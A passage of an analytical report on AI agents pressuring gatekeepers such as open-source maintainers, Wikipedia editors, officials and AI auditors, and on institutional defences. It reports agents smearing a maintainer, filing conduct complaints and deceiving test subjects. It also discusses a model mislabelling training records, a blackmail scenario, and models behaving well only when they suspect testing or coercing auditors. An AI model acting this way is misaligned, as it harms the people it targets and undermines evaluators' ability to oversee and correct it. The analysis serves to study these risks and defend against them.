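Attrition gains an attacker little beyond delay unless the replacement is easier to influence. Jia Tan, who took over much of the work on xz, is the clearest example of a successor who suited the attackers. Nobody has shown that officials who left were replaced by people who were easier to influence. For election chiefs, at least, there is reason to doubt it, because the new ones have long experience.

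The American surveys give stronger evidence of officials staying in their jobs but avoiding the subjects and settings that bring trouble than of officials leaving. The scientists who stopped commenting on contested topics withdrew in the same way. Withdrawal is often better for an attacker than a resignation, because it leaves no vacancy for a braver person to fill and nothing for a journalist to report. The attrition claim is therefore right that counting reversed decisions misses most of the damage, but it puts too much weight on people leaving.

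### The people who check AI companies

The people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour are a much smaller group. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is one of several voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Government bodies such as AISI also evaluate models, and future laws may create regulators who can block them.

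No AI agent is known to have run a campaign against an AI evaluator, auditor or regulator. The agents that deceived people in AISI's July tests targeted outsiders, such as the maintainer of myNetwork, rather than the staff running the tests. OpenAI has subpoenaed AI policy groups, but people did that, not AI agents. Concern about these roles rests on comparison with others that have come under pressure.

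AI auditors have most of the features that make a gatekeeper worth attacking. They are easy to identify because technical reports usually name their authors. In an audit of one company, a single lead auditor's doubts might determine how the report describes a model.

Auditors will also have to rely heavily on their own judgment. The White House's minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so some may start work before they know the standards. Even with a standard, the technical evidence can be ambiguous. In AISI's simulations, for example, the newer Anthropic models behaved well but often suspected they were being tested. Competent auditors could disagree about whether that result is reassuring or inconclusive, and either conclusion could draw an accusation of bias that most readers could not assess.

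AI auditors and regulators may not have their employers' support. If the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, as is usual in financial auditing, the auditor's firm could lose a client. An agent that questions one auditor's competence then only has to persuade the firm to assign someone else. Regulators work for public agencies, but the firings of health officers show that elected superiors can dismiss officials they find inconvenient.

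These posts differ from others in how much their decisions are worth. Suppose a critical audit would delay a model by a month and cost its developer $100 million, an invented figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of softening the audit would be worth $100,000 to the developer, while an agent's campaign against one person would cost about $61 by the earlier estimate. Someone other than the developer could also run the campaign, since an investor would gain from an early release and a customer who depends on the product might too.

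These positions are less open to requests from strangers, which is the remaining feature. An auditor deals with a known client that has a contract and a public reputation to protect. A company caught smearing its auditor could lose far more than a month's sales, but an anonymous shareholder or enthusiast doesn't have these reasons for restraint.

In AI evaluation, unlike in a pull request review or an election, the system under review may act as though it has a stake in the result. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled records to influence how future models would be trained. An evaluator whose report could lead a developer to retrain or withdraw a model is in a similar position to the executive in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

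### Whether this could contribute to a catastrophe

Pressure on evaluators could increase catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of millions of deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Some dangerous models may give only faint warning signs before release. Recognising these signs takes rare expertise, and acting on them takes a willingness to delay a very valuable product on incomplete evidence. Pressure could weaken that willingness or drive out the people who have it. A dangerous model could then be released, and the harm may be impossible to undo.

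AI evaluators are fewer and harder to replace than the other officials in this section. The United States has thousands of local election officials, many of whom have experienced deputies. If only 20 people could competently judge whether a certain kind of model was deceiving its testers, losing two would remove a tenth of them, and a field this young has few deputies to take their place. An appeal court can also correct a ruling that a judge made out of fear, but a model that an evaluator has cleared may never be checked again.

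Pressure could weaken an audit even if the evaluator never approved a model they thought unsafe. The evaluator could leave out a test likely to cause a dispute, or write "limited evidence" where a bolder colleague would have written "serious concern", and an outsider reading the finished report could not tell. Local officials who avoid controversial topics are doing much the same thing.

There are good reasons to doubt that agents will cause a catastrophe this way. An agent's attempt to coerce its evaluator would be strong evidence against releasing it, because evaluators look for this kind of behaviour. The agent could avoid this by hiding the source of the attack, but it would then have to make an anonymous accusation believable to people who know the evaluator's work.

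A capable model could pass an audit more easily by behaving well whenever it suspected a test than by coercing the auditor. Such suspicions already appear often in model outputs. This method requires no research on the auditor and creates no witness. Developers also have simpler options, such as choosing a lenient auditor or limiting what the auditor can see. Because current commitments are voluntary, a company might even release a model despite a bad audit. The auditor would then have little power to block the release, and coercing them would achieve little.

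The comparison with public officials may mislead too. Election results and vaccine rules divide voters, and political leaders have named the judges and officials they blame. Far fewer people follow arguments over how to interpret a model's test results, so fewer would be receptive to a smear against an auditor. That could change quickly if a well-known model were held back and its users wanted somebody to blame.

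Several people usually check an important model, but this helps only if pressure does not reach them all. Suppose three independent teams each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent. If pressure raises one team's chance to 50 percent, the combined chance rises to 2 percent. If it raises all three to 50 percent, the combined chance is 12.5 percent, more than 15 times the original. A campaign against one auditor is therefore a modest danger as long as the others are unaffected. The danger is much greater if every evaluator expects trouble for reporting a flaw, and that expectation could develop without any agent taking part.

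## Lawsuits and formal complaints used as pressure

A smear works only if people read it, and agents have done little to make readers easier to attract. Lawsuits and formal complaints can apply pressure without a public audience, because a court or regulator usually has to process what it receives and the person named usually has to respond. Unlike a hostile blog post, a lawsuit is risky for a maintainer to ignore, because a defendant who doesn't respond can lose by default.

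### How a weak claim does its damage

The plaintiff in a SLAPP doesn't need to win, because having to defend the case already punishes the defendant. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, says these lawsuits can last months or years and take up the defendant's time, energy and money. CIMA, an American centre that studies support for independent media, adds that a journalist may have to travel hundreds of miles to defend a case. Some countries also freeze defendants' bank accounts or require them to pay a deposit into court.

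Suppose someone sues a moderator for $100,000 with a 5 percent chance of winning, and the defence costs $50,000. If each side pays its own lawyers, as is normal in the United States, the moderator expects to lose $5,000 in damages and $50,000 in legal costs, so giving in saves money if it costs less than $55,000. In England, the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs. If both sides spend $50,000 and the winner recovers 70 percent of it, the moderator's expected loss falls to $23,500. That is still nearly five times the expected damages, and a cautious moderator may worry more about the small chance of having to pay both sides' lawyers.

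Lawsuits are expensive for claimants as well as defendants, which is one reason strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs) have mostly been a tactic of the rich. An agent that drafts the documents can remove much of the claimant's expense without removing the defendant's. A moderator who is sued could also use an agent, but people with $100,000 at stake generally want a lawyer.

The term "strategic lawsuit against public participation" comes from the American sociologist Penelope Canan and the American lawyer George Pring. In *Studying Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation*, they explain that they began their research after noticing that more and more environmental advocates were being sued for large damages. In a typical case, a property developer sued residents who had objected to its plans. Pring and Canan later wrote a book about people sued for ordinary acts such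 as circulating a petition, testifying at a public hearing or filing an official complaint.

The original victims of strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs) were people trying to influence a gatekeeper, such as a planning board. A gatekeeper who sued someone over an AI-written complaint could therefore be the one bringing the SLAPP. The research supports protecting people from baseless lawsuits, but it does not support protecting officials from complaints.

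### How many SLAPPs there are in Europe

The main European count comes from the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), an alliance of more than 110 campaigning organisations. By the end of 2024 it had documented 1,303 cases in 43 countries since 2010, according to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*. The total had risen by 254 in a year, but 87 of those were older cases that CASE had only just found. The other 167 were new lawsuits from 2024, compared with 166 in 2023. The 2024 figure will probably grow as CASE finds more cases from that year.

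Few of these cases resemble pressure on a maintainer or moderator, since the usual target is an individual journalist. In the 2023 data, businesses and businesspeople brought 45.2 percent of the cases, and politicians and public officials brought 35.5 percent, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*. Officials therefore appear mainly as plaintiffs. Corruption was the most common subject.

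Deciding which cases to count is difficult. CASE's *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024) defines a SLAPP as legal action used to harass or intimidate someone and to restrict free expression on a matter of public interest. It acknowledges that the label is "a value judgement", because an improper purpose can only be inferred from the circumstances. Its researchers find cases through member organisations, contacts and the targets themselves, and assess them against a list of typical features. This method finds examples well but cannot produce a reliable rate, since a country with an active member organisation will tend to report more cases.

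Wragg (2024), in *SLAPPs in England and Wales*, checked the British entries in CASE's public database and found serious errors. CASE had reported 29 British cases from 2010 to 2022, but the database contained only 26, and seven of those were duplicates. Wragg argues that many of the remaining 19 were not SLAPPs. In one, the energy company EDF sought £5 million from protesters who had occupied a power station. The protesters had admitted aggravated trespass, and the company said the sum represented its costs, although the claim looks like intimidation. In another, the businessman Arron Banks sued the journalist Carole Cadwalladr over a TED talk. The trial judge said it was not fair to call the case a SLAPP, and Banks later won part of it on appeal.

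The Society of Media Lawyers, whose members act for both claimants and defendants, funded Wragg's study. In Inforrm's *The Society of Media Lawyers and the anti-SLAPP May offensive* (2026), the society calls the evidence of a widespread British problem "threadbare". Both the society and CASE, which campaigns for new laws, have an interest in the outcome. The duplicates are clearly a mistake, regardless of who funded the study. Wragg also argues that a case which reached a judgment is unlikely to have been a SLAPP. This argument is weaker, because a defendant may have spent years and a great deal of money before getting a judgment.

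Much of the disagreement is about cases that neither side can count. CASE believes most silencing happens before any lawsuit, through threatening letters that often forbid the recipient to discuss them. The society replies that campaigners give no examples. Both could be right, because a journalist who drops a story after such a letter has little reason to publicise the letter. Gatekeepers who quietly give in to a smear are hard to count for the same reason.

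American data support the view that many alleged SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation) are weak. Columbia Journalism Review reports that judges wholly or partly dismissed 66 percent of a group of them brought against news outlets, compared with 49 percent of cases overall in 2024. Judges dismissed no part of the remaining cases, roughly a third, so the label is a poor guide to whether a particular claim has merit.

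### Three disputes near gatekeeping

Three recent disputes were closer to gatekeeping than most of CASE's cases. People brought all of them, without any known involvement by AI agents.

In June 2023, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, who run the research-checking blog Data Colada, published evidence that someone had falsified data in four papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. They had already taken their concerns to Harvard, which placed her on leave after its own investigation. In August, Gino, who denies any misconduct, sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million. Donors gave more than $300,000 to an online appeal for the bloggers' defence, which the organisers estimated could cost between $50,000 and $600,000, depending on how far the case went.

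In September 2024, a federal judge dismissed all the claims against the bloggers and the defamation claims against Harvard. He let Gino's breach-of-contract claim against Harvard proceed, and the university revoked her tenure the following May. The bloggers had no power over her job. Like Demir, the student who warned the myNetwork maintainer about malware, they supplied evidence to the people who could act on it. Gino had a career to defend, so the dismissal doesn't prove that she sued to silence them. But the dismissal took 13 months, and a less famous critic could not have counted on strangers to cover the legal bills.

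The second dispute involved volunteer editors directly. In July 2024, the Indian news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation in the Delhi High Court over a Wikipedia article that reported accusations that the agency had served as a propaganda tool for the government. ANI asked for 20 million rupees, about $240,000. The court ordered the foundation to disclose information about three editors, and when the foundation was slow to comply, a judge threatened to have Wikipedia blocked in India. The court also objected to a Wikipedia article about the lawsuit, and the foundation took that article down in October.

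The foundation and ANI then agreed that the foundation would deliver the court papers to the editors itself, which kept their names from the public. In April 2025, India's Supreme Court ruled that a separate order to remove the disputed material was too broad and set it aside. In May it overturned the order against the article about the case. The defamation claim was still undecided at that point. A news agency is entitled to ask a court whether an article defames it, and the foundation had lawyers to respond. For the three editors, however, the main danger was losing their anonymity, and they faced that threat before any court had decided whether they had written anything unlawful.

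The third dispute involved subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and in 2025 the company used that case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small AI policy group. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home in August and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill Encode supported.

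OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had chosen to take part in the case by filing a brief that supported Musk's position. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. That is a reasonable explanation for the funding questions, but it doesn't explain the interest in a state bill. It is also a weak explanation for the subpoena to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had filed no such brief. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the request amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him.

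Calvin said that Encode objected in writing and that OpenAI did not pursue the documents. SB 53 became law that September. The subpoenas were not strictly SLAPPs, because OpenAI did not sue the nonprofits or seek damages. They still created legal work for very small organisations, and a group that expects a company to demand its messages may be more careful about what it writes to a legislator.

Legal pressure produced few lasting concessions in these disputes. The Data Colada posts stayed up, the ANI article survived and SB 53 passed. Each target had unusual help from donors, a large foundation or press attention. A sole maintainer who received a lawyer's letter over a rejected pull request might have no such help.

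### What AI does to the price of procedure

Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern governments rely on procedures being hard to use. They design legal and regulatory procedures assuming that only a small share of eligible people will use them. AI undermines that assumption because it can read the rules and write the letters they require.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for existing cases of agentic flooding. They use the term for when AI agents substantially strain a government service by causing a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to it. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots, and in almost all the cases they found, a person had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it by hand.

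They searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries, using a language model to suggest 2,288 services that might have experienced a surge. To be included, a case had to meet three criteria:

- There was a plausible and specific way in which AI could make the service easier to use.
- Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to AI.

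Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions passed screening, fewer than one in 20 of the candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases (69 percent), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

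Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data cannot prove AI caused the surges or show how common such surges are. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. They add that any other explanation would have to account for officials in many countries and services independently making the same mistake.

The officials may not be independent, which weakens that argument. They read the same news, and AI prose is easy to notice. An overloaded agency also has a reason to blame something outside its control. Australia's government, for example, cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back fees for freedom of information (FOI) requests, a proposal its opponents called undemocratic. But the criteria leave out surges that nobody has publicly linked to AI. They probably also miss services that use short online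 forms, where an AI-assisted application looks like any other. The data are good evidence that AI is adding to the work of some services, but they don't reliably show how much.

Courts are a particular concern because they cannot ignore a claim. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shah and Levy, which found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of US federal cases brought by people without a lawyer. Those cases had also become longer on average. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but other causes, such as the price of lawyers, are possible. Many of these people may have had good claims that they could not previously afford to bring.

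A longer claim costs the defendant more, even when the claim is bad. Suppose a defendant's lawyer charges $400 an hour and reads 30 pages an hour. A 20-page claim costs about $270 to read, and a 300-page one costs $4,000. Someone using AI can produce the longer version at almost no extra cost, so a claimant who only wants to be thorough can impose the same expense as one who wants to cause trouble.

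Chatbots may also encourage people to take a dispute further than they otherwise would. Koebler, who reported on the lawsuit that the "Baby Mia" agent filed against Meta, had been receiving many AI-generated emails from people with minor technical problems. Their chatbots or agents had persuaded them to contact journalists. These people's complaints could reach several recipients without any hostile plan on their part.

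### Complaints to British public bodies

British public bodies have described the same change in their workloads. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported that complaints had grown sharply in number and length, and that many public servants blamed chatbots. Staff had more work on the same budgets, and some complaints cited sources that were irrelevant or did not exist. A month earlier, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) described an annual report from Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales. The council had noticed more complaints about adult and children's services that were likely to have involved AI, and said it had seen the same pattern in its other processes.

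The best figures are for freedom of information (FOI) requests, not complaints. British central government bodies received 94,526 FOI requests in 2025, up 14 percent from 83,041 in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005, according to Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates these requests, says only that AI "may explain" the increase. Scotland's information commissioner also reported record numbers of requests and attributed them to several factors, according to mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026).

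Officials' impressions of AI use in complaints need some care because so many people now use AI. Freedman reports that 63 percent of the British population had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026. If all those people used it to write their complaints, most complaints would look AI-written even if the total had not risen. A letter's style therefore doesn't show whether the person would have complained without AI.

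The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says that staff find AI-assisted requests long, repetitive and sometimes so wordy that it is hard to tell what the person wants. People also use AI to answer follow-up questions, which produces more long emails. But the regulator treats AI like any other writing technology. A request remains valid even if a chatbot wrote all of it and misquoted the law. Authorities can consider refusing requests meant only to disrupt their work, or sent in bulk by a group as part of a campaign. These grounds predate chatbots and depend on the purpose and burden of a request.

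### A flooded service and a targeted official

Flooding strains an organisation, but a complaint about one official's conduct puts that person's career at risk. Suppose ten people share 100 extra information requests that each take two hours. Each of them loses 20 hours, and their manager can see why the backlog has grown. A single complaint to a professional regulator might also take 20 hours to answer, but one person has to do all of it. They may also spend months worrying about losing their licence, and may have to mention the investigation when applying for another job. Peetz and colleagues' survey showed how stressful scientists can find a complaint to their employer.

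A targeted complaint also needs much less AI than a flood of complaints, because one plausible allegation can be enough to open an investigation. A single false allegation is also harder to notice than a surge, which shows up in an agency's statistics. Schmitz and colleagues counted ten cases of flooding with regulatory complaints, but their figures measure the load on the service, not how many complaints were about a named person or whether any of them changed what that person did.

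Coercion is harder to recognize in a formal complaint than in a blog post, because any complaint about a decision contains a demand and many forms require the name of the person responsible. A parent who asks a council to reconsider a child's care plan, for example, may have to identify the social worker who wrote it. More useful signs are whether the complainant wants a correction or a penalty, and whether they offer to drop an allegation of misconduct in return for a different decision. If the social worker really did something wrong, the public has an interest in hearing about it whatever happens to the care plan, so a complainant who offers to keep quiet is using the allegation as leverage.

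TomWikiAssist's conduct complaint against a Wikipedia editor did not include an offer to drop it in exchange for approval, but an operator could easily do worse. They could ask an agent to read everything a licensed official had written and draft a complaint about the least defensible sentence, then mention the draft to the official before a decision was due. Even an accurate complaint would be a threat if the operator planned to withhold it in exchange for approval.

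An agent cannot sue in its own name, so a lawsuit needs another claimant, which is a disadvantage for an attacker compared with publishing a smear. The Meta lawsuit needed Joe Thomas as its claimant, and he could be questioned about it. Targets have less protection against complaints to regulators or employers, because many of these bodies accept anonymous complaints or do little to check who sent them.

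### Ordinary complainants and malicious ones

Most of the people behind AI-written complaints appear to be using their rights in good faith. Schmitz and colleagues concluded this about their 84 cases, and it is consistent with what happened when earlier technology made government easier to contact. In Boston, an app for requesting city services led to a 33 percent increase in reports. Residents had presumably noticed problems such as potholes before, but found reporting them too much trouble.

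The ease of filing may similarly explain why people now challenge refusals of benefits more often in the German social courts, although Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of success have improved. A failed claim is not necessarily abusive. Someone who has lost an income has good reason to try a free appeal with a small chance of success, and before chatbots the paperwork put many such people off. The old system discouraged weak claims, but also strong ones from people who wrote badly or were afraid of officials.

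Malicious use exists, but there is little evidence about it. Some people in the dataset acted dishonestly for personal gain, such as Brazilians who used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits, but this defrauds a service rather than putting pressure on an official. A few cases involved organised campaigns that sent FOI requests in bulk or challenged large numbers of American voter registrations. The voter challenges are the most relevant to gatekeepers because local election offices have to deal with them, often while facing hostility over the same elections. None of Schmitz and colleagues' ten illustrative cases involves a false complaint against a named official to change a decision.

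Such complaints may still occur without becoming publicly known, because the official would have to recognise the purpose and be willing to discuss an allegation of misconduct in public, and the regulator would normally keep the file confidential. Courts have long dealt with vexatious litigants, who file one meritless claim after another. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the effort of filing claims has kept such litigants rare enough for courts to handle individually, and that AI agents could make them much more common.

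Treating AI-written complaints as suspicious would be a poor way to find the malicious ones. Suppose ten complaints in 1,000 are malicious and AI wrote all ten. If 63 percent of the honest complainants also used AI, about 634 complaints would look AI-written, and fewer than 2 percent of those would be malicious. Rejecting them all would stop the ten attacks but also discard about 624 honest complaints. Authorities in Germany and Japan have already dismissed batches of consultation responses that they linked to AI, and those batches could easily have included a resident's real objection.

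Some people make false complaints in good faith. The ICO warns that AI-drafted requests may cite rulings that do not exist, and a chatbot can likewise invent a rule about an official's duties. A person who believes the invented rule may accuse a social worker of breaking it. The complainant would probably withdraw the accusation if someone explained the mistake, but until then the social worker has to answer a false allegation of misconduct, just as they would if it were malicious.

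## How institutions can protect the people who decide

In the model of a gatekeeper's choice, an institution can make an attack less likely, reduce or absorb the harm it does, or raise the penalty for giving in. It can also lower the attacker's chance of success, so that fewer attacks are worth the effort. No published trials appear to have tested any of these defences against agents that attack reputations. The evidence comes from theory, efforts to control spam, and a few incidents in which a defence failed or held.

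### Sharing the decision

If five reviewers decide by majority and all of them would refuse, an attacker has to change three minds instead of one. Suppose each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of giving way, independently of the others. Adding the chances that exactly three, four or five give way produces:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The attacker's chance of success falls from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent. If a merged change is worth $500 to the attacker, a $21 campaign against a single reviewer is worthwhile because the expected gain is $50. Attacking the panel takes five such campaigns, which cost $105, for an expected gain of about $4.

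The result depends heavily on how firm each reviewer is and how divided the panel already was:

| Chance that each opposed reviewer gives way | Attacker succeeds if all five oppose | Attacker succeeds if two already approve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 27% |
| 30% | 16% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% |

A panel of easily frightened people is worse than one such person. A panel also gives little protection when the decision is close, because the attacker needs only one more vote. This often matters less than it seems, since a close decision could reasonably have gone either way, but an AI audit with ambiguous signs of danger is an exception.

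Sharing a decision can also weaken each reviewer's resolve. The maintainer in the earlier example valued keeping a change out at $1,000 and expected a $200 penalty for letting it in, so only an expected harm above $1,200 would change the decision. If that maintainer's vote settled the outcome only a quarter of the time, voting to keep the change out would be worth $250. With the same $200 penalty for voting to let it in, an expected harm just above $450 would be enough.

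Dal Bó (2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if they can reward decisive votes differently from others. Suppose the outsider promises each member a large bribe if their yes vote is decisive and a trivial one if it isn't. Members who care only about the outcome do better by voting yes, whatever they expect the others to do. They all vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider never pays the large bribe. Threats could work the same way if the outsider threatened to smear anyone whose refusal was decisive and only to pester anyone else who refused.

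Adding members to a committee does not necessarily protect it. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that larger committees, transparent votes and voting in turn all make a committee cheaper to buy. The cheapest method is to openly offer small bribes to a large majority, who accept because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. Requiring a larger majority, combined with having diverse members, makes the committee more expensive to buy. *A Capture Theory of Committees* is more favourable to larger committees, but only if every member has a decisive vote.

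Requiring all five reviewers to approve would meet that condition. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of coercing each reviewer, the chance of coercing all five is one in 100,000. But unanimity also lets one frightened reviewer block an approval, and an attacker who wants a refusal has a 41 percent chance of coercing at least one. The rule therefore suits a project trying to keep out malware much better than a board that has to certify an election.

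### Hiding who decides

An attacker cannot threaten people they cannot identify, or punish votes they cannot see. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, discovered in November 2025 that this protection had failed. Someone had exploited a bug in OpenReview, the website that handles its peer review, to collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 papers, 45 percent of the conference's total. (Area chairs weigh the reviews and write the summary on which a decision rests.) A commenter then posted reviewers' names on 600 papers. The organisers found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe several reviewers.

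In its later retrospective, ICLR adds that the reports began immediately after the leak and that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The timing is good evidence that anonymity had been protecting reviewers, although the publicity may also have prompted people to report things they would otherwise have ignored.

Other conferences affected by the leak threatened penalties. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* treats any use of the leaked names as a serious violation, and ACL, which runs conferences on language technology, warned of rejected papers and multi-year bans. These penalties deter researchers who want to publish again but would do little against an outsider or an anonymous agent. ICLR traced many of its cases to people outside its community.

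When reviewers are anonymous, an author cannot tell whether a hostile review came from a rival. An institution can reduce this problem by knowing who the reviewers are while keeping their names from the public. At ICLR, area chairs can flag poor reviews, and the conference removes repeat offenders from its pool of reviewers without naming them to authors.

Maintainers would find this harder to copy because their work is public. A project could still publish refusals from a shared account, so an attacker would have to guess who wrote them. But contributors could then no longer ask the person who refused their code what was wrong with it, which is how many of them learn.

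### Written rules and standard replies

A written rule reduces the harm to a gatekeeper by shifting some of the blame to the policy. It also raises the penalty for giving in to pressure, since colleagues can see that an exception broke the rule.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now prohibits agents from opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting. Contributors must disclose their use of AI, and maintainers close AI-generated pull requests for issues reserved for newcomers. An earlier version only told people to be wary of posting AI output and to make sure they understood the changes they proposed. Under the stricter wording, maintainers have fewer judgments to make and defend.

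NumPy's *AI Policy* also bans pull requests that an agent submits on its own, but allows AI-written code that a person has checked and submitted. The Carpentries, which teaches researchers to program, bans contributions by agents and supplies a standard reply for maintainers to post when something appears to break its policy. A standard reply gives an attacker little to quote as evidence of one person's prejudice.

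These rules did not prevent the best-known attack. Matplotlib already required a human contributor in February, and MJ Rathbun portrayed enforcement of that requirement as discrimination. The rule was more useful afterwards, because Shambaugh did not have to justify a personal preference. He could reply on the pull request that closing it followed the project's policy and that the maintainers reserved such issues for new programmers.

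Rules also exclude some honest people. Matplotlib tells contributors not to use AI for problems they could not solve without it. Under that rule, a biologist who finds a bug but can't fix it without AI can only report it for someone else to solve, even if an AI system has written a correct fix. Matplotlib does allow AI translation and proofreading, which protects people who are less confident in English.

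### Controls on who can submit

Limits on submissions reduce the number of requests a maintainer has to refuse, and so the number of occasions for an attack. In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people who can already change the code. In June it introduced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit. When someone reaches the cap, software refuses any further pull requests, so no maintainer's name appears on the decision.

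GitHub quotes satisfied maintainers, including one from AutoGPT who said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Even OpenClaw, whose software ran MJ Rathbun, had been building its own bots to fight spam. But GitHub chose which testimonials to publish, and it released no comparison of projects before and after they adopted the cap.

The cap would not have protected Shambaugh, because a single pull request was enough to provoke the attack. GitHub also acknowledges that a limit in one project does nothing about someone who submits to hundreds. Projects can exempt trusted contributors, but anyone who hijacked an exempt account would escape the cap too. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told other members of the GRASS mapping software project that he had exempted nobody for this reason, not even close collaborators.

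Accepting pull requests only from collaborators would have kept out MJ Rathbun and the agent that targeted myNetwork. It would also have excluded all newcomers, including people like Sinan Can Demir, who was looking for projects to contribute to when he found the malware. GitHub (2026) has since let projects stop outsiders from opening issues as well. A project that did this would receive fewer baseless complaints, but outsiders would find it harder to report security flaws.

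Vouch, a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, is a compromise between keeping a project open and closing it. People can contribute only after someone in the project has vouched for them, and a project can "denounce" those who behave very badly (Willison, 2026). Each project sets its own criteria. *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (It's FOSS) reports that projects can combine their lists, so a contributor trusted by one can be recognised by others.

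Vouching would have made the false accounts in the myNetwork case less useful, because nobody trustworthy knew them. It would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, who spent months sending useful patches to xz and would have been easy to vouch for. Vouching most disadvantages newcomers without contacts. Shared lists of denounced people could also be used to attack someone, because if one project's maintainers believed a false accusation, many other projects might exclude that person too.

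### Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors restricted the text instead of the contributor. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia banned using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors can still use AI for basic copyediting of their own writing, and for translation if they know the original language well enough to check the result. Quartz reports that the vote was 40 to 2.

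Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using AI. The rule gives editors a simple reason to remove an agent's work, so they no longer have to argue over the quality of each paragraph. It doesn't stop a blocked agent from filing a conduct complaint, as TomWikiAssist did.

Enforcement depends on recognising AI-written text. The Wikipedian reports editors saying that an agent can work at a human pace, which would let it avoid the usual signs of a bot. If it also wrote less formulaic prose, editors might never notice it. Under the guideline, reviewers should not act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like AI. This protects honest editors, but it means reviewers have to check facts and sources, which is slower.

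### Fees and limits at public bodies

Public bodies cannot restrict their services to people they know, but they can make it harder to submit things. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments did this in 14 of 84 cases. In Japan, officials blocked some submissions to a consultation based on the internet addresses they came from. A Dutch reform stopped companies from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, which removed a reason to file them in bulk.

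Schmitz and colleagues conclude from earlier surges in demand that such measures work and are quick to introduce. But the measures most burden people who are poor or less comfortable with computers, and charging for a welfare application is illegal in many places. Verifying identities and limiting how often each person can apply would be fairer to people who cannot afford a fee, but it would exclude anyone without the required documents and take time to set up.

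Most of these measures limit the number of complaints, but an attack on one official may need only one. Suppose a regulator charges $50 to file a complaint. Someone with a 5 percent chance of gaining $5,000 by pressuring an official would still expect to gain $250, far more than the $71 it would cost to pay the fee and run an agent. The same fee would deter a resident seeking a $40 refund. A limit on the length of complaints suits this problem better because it reduces the time an official needs to answer each one without charging anyone. It can still harm people with complicated cases, unless they can submit further evidence on request.

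### Support for the target

Institutions can support gatekeepers by absorbing more of the harm themselves, and paying for lawyers has the clearest effect. In the earlier lawsuit example, the moderator expected to lose $55,000 by fighting the case, of which $50,000 was legal costs. If the institution covered those costs, the moderator would save money by giving in only if that cost less than $5,000. A large foundation can afford to do this, but most volunteer projects would need insurance or a shared fund.

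Higher pay is a poor substitute for protection. Dal Bó and colleagues report that Colombian judicial employees who went on strike in 1989 asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors instead of better pay. They were in far more danger than a maintainer is, but a maintainer facing a smear may also need a lawyer more than a stipend.

Removing addresses and family details from data brokers' sites makes gatekeepers harder to research and reduces the risk that an online attack escalates. It cannot hide the public record of their professional work. MJ Rathbun based its accusation of hypocrisy largely on Shambaugh's own contributions to matplotlib, which a maintainer could not delete without damaging the project's history.

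The best example of a prepared target is Shambaugh, who published his reply on 12 February, the day after the attack. On The Shamblog, he credits several advantages:

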